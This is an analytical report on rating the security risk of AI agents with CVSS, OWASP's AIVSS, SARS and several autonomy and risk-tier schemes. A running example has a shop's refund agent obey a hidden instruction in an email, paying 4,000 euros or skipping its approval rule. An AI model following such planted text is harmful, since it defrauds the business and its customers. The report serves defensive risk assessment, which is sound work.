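The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual scale for the severity of software flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it and released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*. The rater answers eleven questions, called base metrics, five of which cover how difficult the attack is. The other six cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, which the attack affects through it.

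Earlier versions of CVSS covered harm to other systems with a single metric, Scope, which FIRST has since retired (*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*). The change suits agents because most of the harm from a hijacked agent falls on the services it can call. OWASP tells raters to count every system the agent can reach through its tools, delegated authority and messages to other agents.

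Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund of 4,000 euros, and the refund agent obeys it. The table uses the metrics and values listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* and Rapid7 (2023).

| Metric | What the rater decides | Values | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where the attacker can reach the flaw | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network: an email is enough |
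| Attack complexity | Whether the attacker must get past protective measures | Low, high | Low: no filter reliably stops the text |
| Attack requirements | Whether the attack needs special conditions | None, present | None |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high | None: anyone can write to the shop |
| User interaction | Whether a person other than the attacker must take part | None, passive, active | Passive (discussed below) |
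| Vulnerable system: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Harm to the agent itself | None, low, high for each | None, high, none |
| Subsequent systems: confidentiality, integrity, availability | Harm to the payments service | None, low, high for each | None, high, none |

These answers give a base score of 8.3, which is "high". CVSS rates scores below 4.0 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The answers come from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), which scored a similar attack on shopping agents. The paper chose passive user interaction, but the refund agent reads its mail without anyone's help, so "none" fits the shop better and would raise the base score to 9.2. The calculations below keep 8.3 to allow comparison with the published score. Using 9.2 would not change the severity band under either version of AIVSS.

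Raters can enter their answers in NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the scoring method converts these answers into a six-digit index and looks it up in a table of 270 scores. Experts set those scores by judging groups of similar flaws. If a flaw is milder than the worst case in its group, the calculator subtracts a little from the score. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes further metrics in *CVSS V4.0* for changes over time and for the user's own environment, though many organisations use only the base score.

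### Weaknesses that consist of text

CVSS can record what the hidden instruction does to the payments service, but it has no metric for the weakness itself, which is how easily planted text can redirect the agent. The closest metric, attack complexity, has only two values, so an email that redirects one model once in fifty attempts and another once in five could receive the same rating for both.

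Teams also normally use a severity score to decide how urgently to install a patch. No patch reliably stops a model from following instructions planted in the text it reads, so they can only limit what a hijacked agent is allowed to do.

Some of the low scores for text-based weaknesses, however, come from how people apply CVSS. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals, and the base score is only 2.1. The raters set attack complexity to high and user interaction to active. Version 0.8 of AIVSS justifies the user interaction rating by the attacker's need to hold a dialogue, but that CVSS metric covers only people other than the attacker. According to the earlier version 0.5, very basic manipulations sometimes work, and indirect injection needs no user to submit a prompt. Rating either metric lower would have raised the score before any adjustment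 for agents.

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *SkillVetBench*, pair CVSS with a separate score for agents. They study skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A language model reads each skill, fills in the CVSS metrics and rates five further properties from 0 to 3:

- Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) measures how easily a user's text can change what the skill does.
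- Data gravity (DG) measures how sensitive the data is.
- Action irreversibility (AI) measures how hard the effects are to undo.
- Blast radius (BR) measures how many people or systems the harm can reach.
- Chain amplification (CA) measures how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others.

SARS = (2×IFR + 1.5×DG + 1.5×AI + 2×BR + 2×CA) / 2.7

The Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) runs from 0 to 10. If the shop packaged the refund agent's instructions and tools as a skill, reasonable ratings would be 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2. The result is 21.5/2.7, or about 8.0, which is high because payments and sent emails are hard to take back and the agent can access every customer's record.

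Hossain and colleagues keep CVSS and SARS separate because merging them would hide cases where they disagree. In their test set, skills that expose data averaged 1.84 on CVSS, while their average ratings give a SARS of about 5.1. But across 1,299 evaluations on their public leaderboard, CVSS rated 164 skills high or critical, while SARS rated only 48 that way.

The share of test skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, depending on which of four models did the rating. Most of those skills were also deliberately malicious, whereas CVSS rates flaws in software built in good faith. The study therefore supports reporting both numbers, but it is weaker evidence of how well either would rank the ordinary agents a company builds for itself.

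### The amplification argument and its ten factors

AIVSS combines the two kinds of measurement into one number. OWASP argues that an agent's abilities multiply the harm from an existing flaw. In its example, a reporting tool has an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The same flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor without further help from the attacker.

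The argument is sound when an attacker would otherwise have to do that work, but it is weaker when the flaw already gives the attacker full control of a machine, because the agent then adds little.

To measure the effect, the rater scores each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The definitions below follow version 0.8. The shop is scored on the assumption that it logs tool calls but not the model's reasons for them, and that the agent keeps no memory between emails.

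| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical work | Acts alone in production | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 1 |
| Natural language | Does not drive its logic | Used for search and answers | Drives planning and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Acts on broad signals | 0.5 |
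| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace its reasons | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Part of a complex group | 0 |
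| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or write code | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **5.5** |

Version 0.5 has the same three levels but no such definitions. It also lists goal-driven planning instead of natural language. The refund agent plans only a few steps within one narrow job, so under version 0.5 it scores 0.5 for planning and 5.0 in total.

### Two formulas, two answers

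Both versions use the term Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), but it means different things in each. In version 0.5, it is the factor total, and the final score is an average:

AARS = sum of the ten factors

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × ThM

The threat multiplier (ThM) is 1.0 when attackers already exploit the weakness and 0.97, the default, when a working demonstration exists. OWASP averages the scores for the flaw and the agent to give them equal weight.

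In version 0.8, AARS is an addition to the CVSS score. It is a share of the gap between that score and 10:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor total / 10) × ThM

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

Here ThM adjusts only the addition and falls to 0.50 when no exploit is known. The mitigation factor defaults to 1.0, the value for weak or absent safeguards, and drops to 0.83 for partial safeguards and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

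For the refund agent, with a demonstrated exploit and no safeguards, the calculations are:

| | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Factor total | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| AARS | 5.0 | 1.7 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.91 |
| Final calculation | (8.3 + 5.0) / 2 × 0.97 | (8.3 + 0.91) × 1.0 |
| AIVSS | **6.5, medium** | **9.2, critical** |

CVSS alone rates the weakness as high. One of the two versions raises that rating and the other lowers it, although the shop and its agent have not changed.

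AIVSS version 0.8 appears to be the latest release. Huang (2026) announced it on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 0.5 included a promise of a version 1.0 "in the near future".

### Why averaging lowers scores

Version 0.5 remained in use after its successor came out. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues used it to assess the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, signed authorisations that tie a payment to a purchase. The researchers identified 48 threats and scored them for five ways of building such a system.

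In one threat, an attacker replays a valid mandate to obtain payments the user did not authorise. Its CVSS score is 8.9. A single agent that reuses the mandate has a factor total of 4.0, which gives:

(8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3

When several agents can use the mandate at the same time, the multi-agent factor rises from 0 to 1 and the final score rises to 6.7. Adding agents raises the score, as intended, but both scores are well below the original 8.9.

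An average lies between its two inputs, so it falls below the CVSS score whenever the factor total is lower. The multiplier of 0.97 reduces it slightly more. The result exceeds the CVSS score only if:

AARS > CVSS × (2/0.97 − 1), or about 1.06 × CVSS

The factor total would have to exceed 9.45 to raise the replay attack's CVSS score. To reach that total, the agent would need top marks on almost every factor, including the ability to change its own tools or code. If a CVSS score is above about 9.4, even the highest possible factor total cannot raise it.

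AIVSS uses the CVSS severity bands, so a security team that sees 6.3 will treat the flaw as medium, even though the score does reflect some amplification. Under version 0.5, an ordinary program with none of the ten factors would get 4.3 for the same flaw.

Aviv and colleagues built demonstrations for the eight threats that AIVSS rated high, so they did not demonstrate mandate replay. They did demonstrate poisoning an agent's context, which has a lower CVSS score (8.3) than mandate replay but a factor total of 6.5, giving it an AIVSS score of 7.2.

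OWASP's own examples show how common the reduction is:

| Weakness | CVSS | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 8.3, revised to 9.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
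| Supply chain | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

AIVSS version 0.5 lowered eight of the ten scores and raised one. The largest drop was for a compromised software library that takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. OWASP wrote that the low factor total "correctly moderates" the CVSS score, because the agent's abilities play little part in the attack. That is a good reason not to raise the score, but lowering it understates the harm, because the owner loses control of the computer whether or not the agent's abilities play a part.

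### What version 0.8 fixes

Version 0.8 fixes the arithmetic problem. Before any reduction for safeguards, the amount it adds to the CVSS score is never negative and never raises the total above 10. With the factor totals that Aviv and colleagues used, mandate replay would score 9.3 for a single agent and 9.4 for several agents.

However, the new formula bunches scores near the top of the scale. Seven of OWASP's ten examples are now critical and the other three are high, whereas CVSS alone rates only three as critical. OWASP advises readers to treat scores within one band as equivalent, so a team with all ten weaknesses would have seven equal first priorities.

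The formula also cannot reorder flaws that share the same factor scores, threat multiplier and mitigation factor. For flaws in the refund agent with a demonstrated exploit and no safeguards, it simplifies to:

AIVSS = 5.3 + 0.47 × CVSS

Among these flaws, the one with the highest CVSS score always ranks first, as it would without AIVSS. A flaw with no impact, and therefore a CVSS score of 0, would still receive 5.3. Differences in exploit maturity can change the order. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 that attackers already exploit would get 9.1, ahead of an 8.3 flaw with no known exploit, which would get 8.8. OWASP's examples all use the same multiplier, and their order changes because the project rescores the factors for each weakness. This rescoring depends heavily on judgement, and raters may also disagree over CVSS. For nearly the same supply-chain scenario, the factor total was 1.0 in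 AIVSS version 0.5 and 6.5 in version 0.8.

The factors overlap with CVSS as well. A rater who follows OWASP's advice counts the systems within the agent's reach twice, first as subsequent systems in CVSS and again under "tools" in AIVSS. Hossain and colleagues noticed a similar overlap in their own score, so they gave less weight to data sensitivity and irreversibility. AIVSS weights all ten factors equally. Better logs would therefore reduce the refund agent's score by the same amount as tighter limits on its payments key and database account, although only the limits would stop a stranger from obtaining 4,000 euros.

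Suppose the shop introduces those limits. If the rater lowers the tools factor from 1 to 0.5, the score falls from 9.2 to 9.1. If the rater instead treats the limits as a strong, tested safeguard, the score falls to 6.2. The rater could also lower the CVSS rating for harm to the payments service. OWASP does not settle which treatment is right, and it describes the lowest mitigation value, 0.67, as provisional.

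OWASP's advice on repairs is more useful than the exact score, and the shop could act on it without calculating one. When most of a score comes from the agent rather than the flaw, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because a patch alone would achieve little. For goal manipulation, the agent accounts for 5.0 of the 7.1 points.

### Dangerous agents with no known flaw

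AIVSS would have nothing to score if the refund agent resisted every planted instruction and ran on fully patched software. The agent could still misread a complaint and send one customer's records to another, or pay 4,000 euros where 40 were due. CVSS is a poor fit for such mistakes, including the deletion of the Replit database, because its score depends on the attacker's location and privileges, and these mistakes involve no attacker.

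One reply is to count unnecessary access as a weakness in itself. OWASP's separate list of risks for language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. The shop's unlimited payments key fits this description. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that OWASP moved the entry from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition.

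The reply covers only access that an agent does not need. A payroll agent may have to read every employee's bank details and move the whole month's wages. Because it needs all of that access, reviewers looking for weaknesses could find nothing wrong. The agent could still do far more damage than most agents with many flaws.

Classifying a whole agent also requires a way to combine its scores. OWASP recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to rate each system high, moderate or low, but gives no rule for deriving the rating from the scores. It warns against averaging the scores and is drafting a companion method based on SSVC's decision trees. Judging by OWASP's examples, the obvious rule of taking the highest score (the high-water mark) would put most agents in the top class.

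The result of any such rule also depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for flaws. An untested agent has the shortest list of known weaknesses, so it would receive the lowest risk class.

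## Classifying agents by autonomy

Several schemes classify agents by autonomy because an organization can rate an agent's autonomy before anyone has looked for security flaws. The organization only has to establish who starts the agent, which actions need approval and who can stop it.

### Why supervision affects risk

If the refund agent misreads a complaint and requests a refund of 4,000 euros instead of 40, an employee who has to approve every refund will probably notice the error. The same check could stop a hijacked agent, so approval protects against both attacks and mistakes. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, warns that an agent can act so quickly that it completes an unintended action before a person has time to intervene.

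Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* that each increase in autonomy adds new kinds of weakness. On their five-level scale, a scripted chatbot without memory has few weaknesses, while an assistant with some memory and planning is open to prompt injection. Agents that plan and call tools in a loop can also misuse those tools or act on poisoned memories, and agents that revise their own strategies can reinforce their own errors. But much of this risk comes from the added memory and tools, so an agent with both would have most of these weaknesses even if a person approved every step.

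*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a more direct case: autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". Its proposal for controlling access to advanced AI would push highly autonomous systems towards the top tier even when their capabilities alone would place them lower. A simple formula shows what multiplication implies:

expected loss per task = chance of a wrong action × chance that nobody stops it × size of the loss

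Less supervision raises the second term, while the data and money the agent can access determine the third. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, lists autonomy among the factors that affect how likely a failure is, and access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions among those that affect how severe it would be.

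Suppose a refund agent wrongly sends out customer records once in 10,000 emails, at a cost of 50,000 euros each time. The expected loss is 5 euros per email, or 50 cents if a reviewer catches nine in ten of these errors. An unsupervised news-summary agent with the same error rate, whose errors cost 10 euros each, has an expected loss of a tenth of a cent. Supervision cuts the refund agent's expected loss by a factor of ten, but that loss is still 500 times the news agent's. Autonomy can therefore show whether one agent has become riskier, but it cannot rank agents that do different jobs, because their errors differ in cost.

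### Feng's five user roles

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role in each. The last column of the table applies the levels to refunds.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Required controls | An agent for refunds |
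|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The user manages the plan and starts or approves each action | An employee opens a complaint and asks the agent to find the order |
| L2 Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | An employee and the agent divide up the inbox |
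| L3 Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond approving or rejecting | The agent handles complaints and asks how generous to be with a regular customer |
| L4 Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action is consequential | Approval requests; conditions that the user can set | The agent pays small refunds and asks before paying large ones |
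| L5 Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read the logs | An emergency off switch | The agent pays every refund, and staff can only watch or shut it down |

The shop's agent is at L4 because it needs approval for refunds above 200 euros. But the payments key does not enforce that limit, so if the agent follows a planted message telling it to refund more without asking, it is in effect at L5.

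The definition of "user" also needs adjusting. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for the refund agent would be the customer. A customer cannot supervise the shop's agent, so the autonomy level is informative only if the shop treats its own staff as the user.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions and which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has low agency but high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. An agent with many tools has high agency, but its autonomy is low if it keeps asking for feedback. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy level separately from its capabilities, and even a very capable agent can work at L1.

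Under one proposal, an outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and would have to renew the certificate after a change such as a new database tool. To measure the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it reached that rate.

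This test could set a sensible ceiling on autonomy, but its result would be misleading if used as a risk class. An error-prone agent would need a lot of help to pass, so it would receive a low level even if its owner ran it unsupervised. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that an L4 agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as an L5 agent.

Researchers already use the levels to describe agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required at least L2 autonomy for the 30 widely used agents they surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They also required write access and the ability to pursue broad goals, because autonomy alone did not identify the systems they wanted to study.

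A level means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales and shows that one of them calls the AI a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng's scale, the user is the collaborator at level 2 and the consultant at level 3. The refund agent's number also varies:

- It is at L4 on Feng's scale, which runs from 1 to 5.
- It fits level 2 of the 0-to-3 scale in *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that trade and pay. Agents at that level make transactions within a policy, and people review them periodically.
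- It fits A3 in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), where A3 agents act alone within set limits and A4 agents can also delegate authority to others.

### The four AWS scopes

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from AWS, sorts agents into four scopes and attaches security controls to each. AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that arranges meetings.

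| Scope | Who starts and approves | Arranging a meeting | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 No agency | A person starts it; it follows fixed steps and can only read | It finds free times and a person books one | Read-only permissions, input checks at each step, activity logs |
| 2 Prescribed agency | A person starts it and approves every change | It proposes a time and sends the invitation after approval | Verified identity for approvers, approvals that expire, a record of each decision |
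| 3 Supervised agency | A person starts it; it then acts alone | It books the best time without asking | Its own identity, limits set at the start, live monitoring, a kill switch |
| 4 Full agency | It starts itself when it detects a suitable event | It reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time | Continuous identity checks, anomaly detection, automatic containment, a tamper-proof override |

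AWS recommends starting in Scope 1 or 2 and moving to higher scopes as the organisation gains experience. It also suggests cutting an agent's autonomy automatically when its behaviour looks suspicious, for example by requiring approvals again.

The refund agent is in Scope 3 if a customer's email counts as a human request, but in Scope 4 if the person who starts it has to work for the shop, because it runs whenever an email arrives. Scope 4 makes more sense for security. Requiring a person to start an agent is useful because someone with authority then decides that it should run, and a stranger who emails the shop has no such authority. However, the agent has only three tools and one narrow job, while AWS associates Scope 4 with comprehensive system access and agents that adapt themselves.

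AWS's later advice on security principles is easier to apply because it deals with individual operations. At first, a person should make the final decision on financial transactions and on sending sensitive information outside the company. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results stay good, the organisation can switch to reviewing that type of operation after the agent has acted, and eventually let the agent handle it alone. The shop might eventually let its agent issue refunds of under 50 euros for broken kettles without review, while a person still approves every other payment.

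### Separating autonomy from access

The refund agent fits the matrix in two ways, which points to a weakness that Huang (2025) describes in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang objects that the single scale from Scope 1 to Scope 4 mixes how independently an agent works with whether it can read or change data. For example, an agent that continuously searches payment records for fraud but cannot change them has no obvious place. Scope 1 covers read-only agents that a person must start, while Scope 4 covers agents that start themselves and are assumed to be able to change systems.

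The objection is correct, and AWS's own text supports it. AWS defines agency as what an agent is allowed to do and autonomy as how freely it acts, and says an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. Yet its comparison table gives agency and autonomy the same rating in every scope, first none, then limited, high and full.

Huang also considers the name "no agency" misleading, because a read-only agent still chooses what to search for and how to combine the results, and could expose confidential data by doing so. The proposed replacement has two axes. One is the type of data access and the other is independence, which Huang confusingly calls "agency level". Each has a value from 1 to 3, and the risk score is their product:

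| | Low: people approve most decisions | Medium: people approve risky operations | High: people review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Write-only (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The refund agent reads and writes, and it needs approval only for large refunds, so it scores 6. At that level, Huang asks for advanced security capabilities and approval from the organisation's leadership. If the shop assumes the agent might ignore the 200-euro rule, the score rises to 9.

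The two axes are an improvement, but multiplying them contradicts one of Huang's examples. Huang describes the read-only fraud detector as inherently less risky than an agent that can write but needs approval, yet the table gives the fraud detector a 3 and the other agent a 2. The scores also leave out the amount of data or money involved, so an agent that can read one order gets the same access score as one that can read every customer's record.

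Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, report the dimensions side by side instead of combining them into one score. Their draft for banks describes an agent by its autonomy tier, its setting, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. It grades twelve classes of action, from reading a file to moving funds and creating further agents, mainly by how hard they are to undo. They write that a fully autonomous read-only agent is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, but that access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably.

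Risk also does not rise steadily across their five autonomy tiers, T0 to T4. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, but software blocks everything outside the agent's limits, and a failure should leave the system in a tested safe state. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable. The refund agent is at T3, and the shop could not classify it as T4 until the payments service itself enforced the 200-euro limit.

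Usage data also suggests that autonomy and risk are distinct. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Anthropic's Claude model rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Most groups scored low on risk, autonomy scores varied widely, and few groups scored high on both.

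| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of a system's status | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Hidden code for stealing API keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A scale based only on autonomy would rank the status checks far above the medical records. The study is limited as evidence about harm because a model supplied the scores, and Anthropic could not see whether the trades were real or whether people reviewed the work later. Anthropic also suspects that many of the riskiest calls were tests, and the low risk score for trading with real money looks doubtful. Still, the study gives little reason to think that a company could use autonomy as a stand-in for risk.

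### Letting the risk decide the autonomy

Another approach is to assess the risk first and then decide how much autonomy to allow. IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, did this with an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
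|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the requester's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample later |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing; people do the work |

This lets one agent have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The shop could let its agent look up orders on its own, require approval for large refunds and let only staff change payment settings. The ratings still need care. For example, Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if an impostor obtains a reset and copies confidential files, changing the password again will not remove the impostor's copies.

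A company that uses an agent's risk class to decide how much autonomy to allow it should leave autonomy out of the first risk rating. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because the class would depend on the supervision it is supposed to determine.

### Stanford's three tiers

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* treats autonomy as one criterion among several. The university requires staff to classify every AI system before deployment and to reclassify it when its abilities change.

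| Tier | Criteria | Examples | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal information only, low-risk data, read-only actions, no outside exposure, easy to reverse | AI search, a research chatbot | A deployment checklist, user awareness of good practice, reassessment by the owner |
| Moderate | Analyses internal business data, informs internal decisions, makes limited use of tools within set workflows | Customer service chatbots, budget forecasts | Also monitoring, accuracy tests and a way to escalate to a person |
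| High | Makes tool calls that affect sensitive data, works across major systems without human oversight, or takes actions that are hard to reverse | Admissions screening, contract changes at scale | Also human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

Stanford assigns a system to a tier if it meets "any of the following" criteria. Read literally, this rule could put one agent in several tiers, since an agent that only reads data might read highly sensitive data. The sensible solution is to use the highest tier that applies.

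The refund agent is high-risk because its emails and payments are hard to reverse. Its class does not depend on its autonomy, since a version that asked for approval before every payment could still take irreversible actions. Stanford separately advises using the lowest autonomy that meets the need and requiring human approval for spending and external communications. The refund agent makes payments and sends emails without approval, so it would need a redesign to follow that advice.

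Stanford also assigns each system to a deployment category. An individual agent uses one person's credentials, an internal workflow agent uses those of a department or service, and an external-facing agent deals directly with outsiders. The refund agent is external-facing. Agents in that category must disclose that they are AI and have output filters, continuous monitoring and a named person on call for incidents. But the refund agent can also take privileged actions at scale, which Stanford considers the main danger of internal workflow agents.

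### ARC's twelve dimensions

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which researchers at the Responsible AI Institute released in July 2026, combines Feng's levels with a much broader questionnaire. The rater picks one of seven agent types, checks which of six properties of agency the agent has, selects its autonomy level, and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. A final checklist of factors such as personal data and financial transactions helps the rater choose controls. Neither the properties of agency nor the checklist affects the tier.

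The last column shows the refund agent's scores, assuming that an outside company runs the payments service and that the agent keeps no memory between emails.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | Acts alone, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | One specific task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
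| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous autonomous loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party systems or several domains | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small scope | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 3 |
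| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Does not combine data | Limited combination | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 2 |
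| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **29** |

The average is 29/12, or about 2.4. Seven scores of 3 put the agent in Tier 3, the highest, and any one of them would have been enough. Each tier has its own set of controls:

- Tier 1 requires standard controls such as documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.
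- Tier 2 adds enhanced controls such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring.
- Tier 3 calls for rigorous controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and may require approval from the company's board.

### Why the average never decides the tier

ARC states its tier rules in terms of both the highest score and the average:

- Tier 1: every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5.
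- Tier 2: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. Levels L3 and L4 also raise a borderline case from Tier 1.
- Tier 3: any score is 3, or the autonomy level is L5.

According to ARC, the average helps to separate the low tier from the medium one. It cannot do so. If every score is 1, the average is exactly 1, so the condition for Tier 1 is always true. For the average to reach 1.5, at least one score has to be 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. Apart from the autonomy level, the rules therefore reduce to:

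tier = the highest of the twelve scores

This is close to the high-water mark in FIPS 199, except that any of twelve dimensions can raise the class. The autonomy level adds little, because autonomy is already one of the twelve. In ARC's examples, L5 agents always have an autonomy score of 3, L3 agents have 2, and L1 and L2 agents have 1.

With three possible scores on each of twelve dimensions, there are 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. One leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the other 527,345, or 99.2%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly across these combinations, but a top score on any one dimension is enough to put an agent in Tier 3.

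Under the rule, an agent's tier also doesn't depend on how widely the risk is spread. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s is in Tier 3 with a total of 14, while an agent that scores 2 on everything is in Tier 2 with a total of 24.

### The seven example agents

ARC applies its method to one typical agent of each type. The scores are illustrations by the framework's creators, not assessments of real products.

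| Agent type | Level | Dimensions scored 3 | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | L5 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 28 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using | L3 | System reach, data egress paths | 25 | 2.08 | 3 |
| Physical, such as a self-driving car | L5 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 23 | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision support | L1–L2 | Data sensitivity | 17 | 1.42 | 3 |
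| Transaction | L3 | None | 15 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | L1 | None | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | None | 14 | 1.17 | 2 |

Four of the seven agents are in the highest tier and none is in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer is in Tier 2, because it stores session memory and has access to confidential source code. All three agents in Tier 2 have averages below 1.5, so their averages are not what put them there.

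The transaction agent's scores do not match the rubric. ARC describes this type as executing purchases, payments and claims, but gives it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. The rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions, which would move the agent to Tier 3 and leave only autocomplete and the knowledge assistant in Tier 2. ARC also gives it 1 for reversibility, meaning fully reversible, which is hard to defend for payments.

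The error matters to the shop because its refund agent fits two of ARC's types. ARC classes customer service agents that resolve tickets independently as autonomous agents, in Tier 3, and agents that handle payments and claims as transaction agents, in Tier 2. A rater who copied the tier from ARC's examples could put the same refund agent in either tier, depending on which type they chose. ARC rightly tells organisations to score each system individually.

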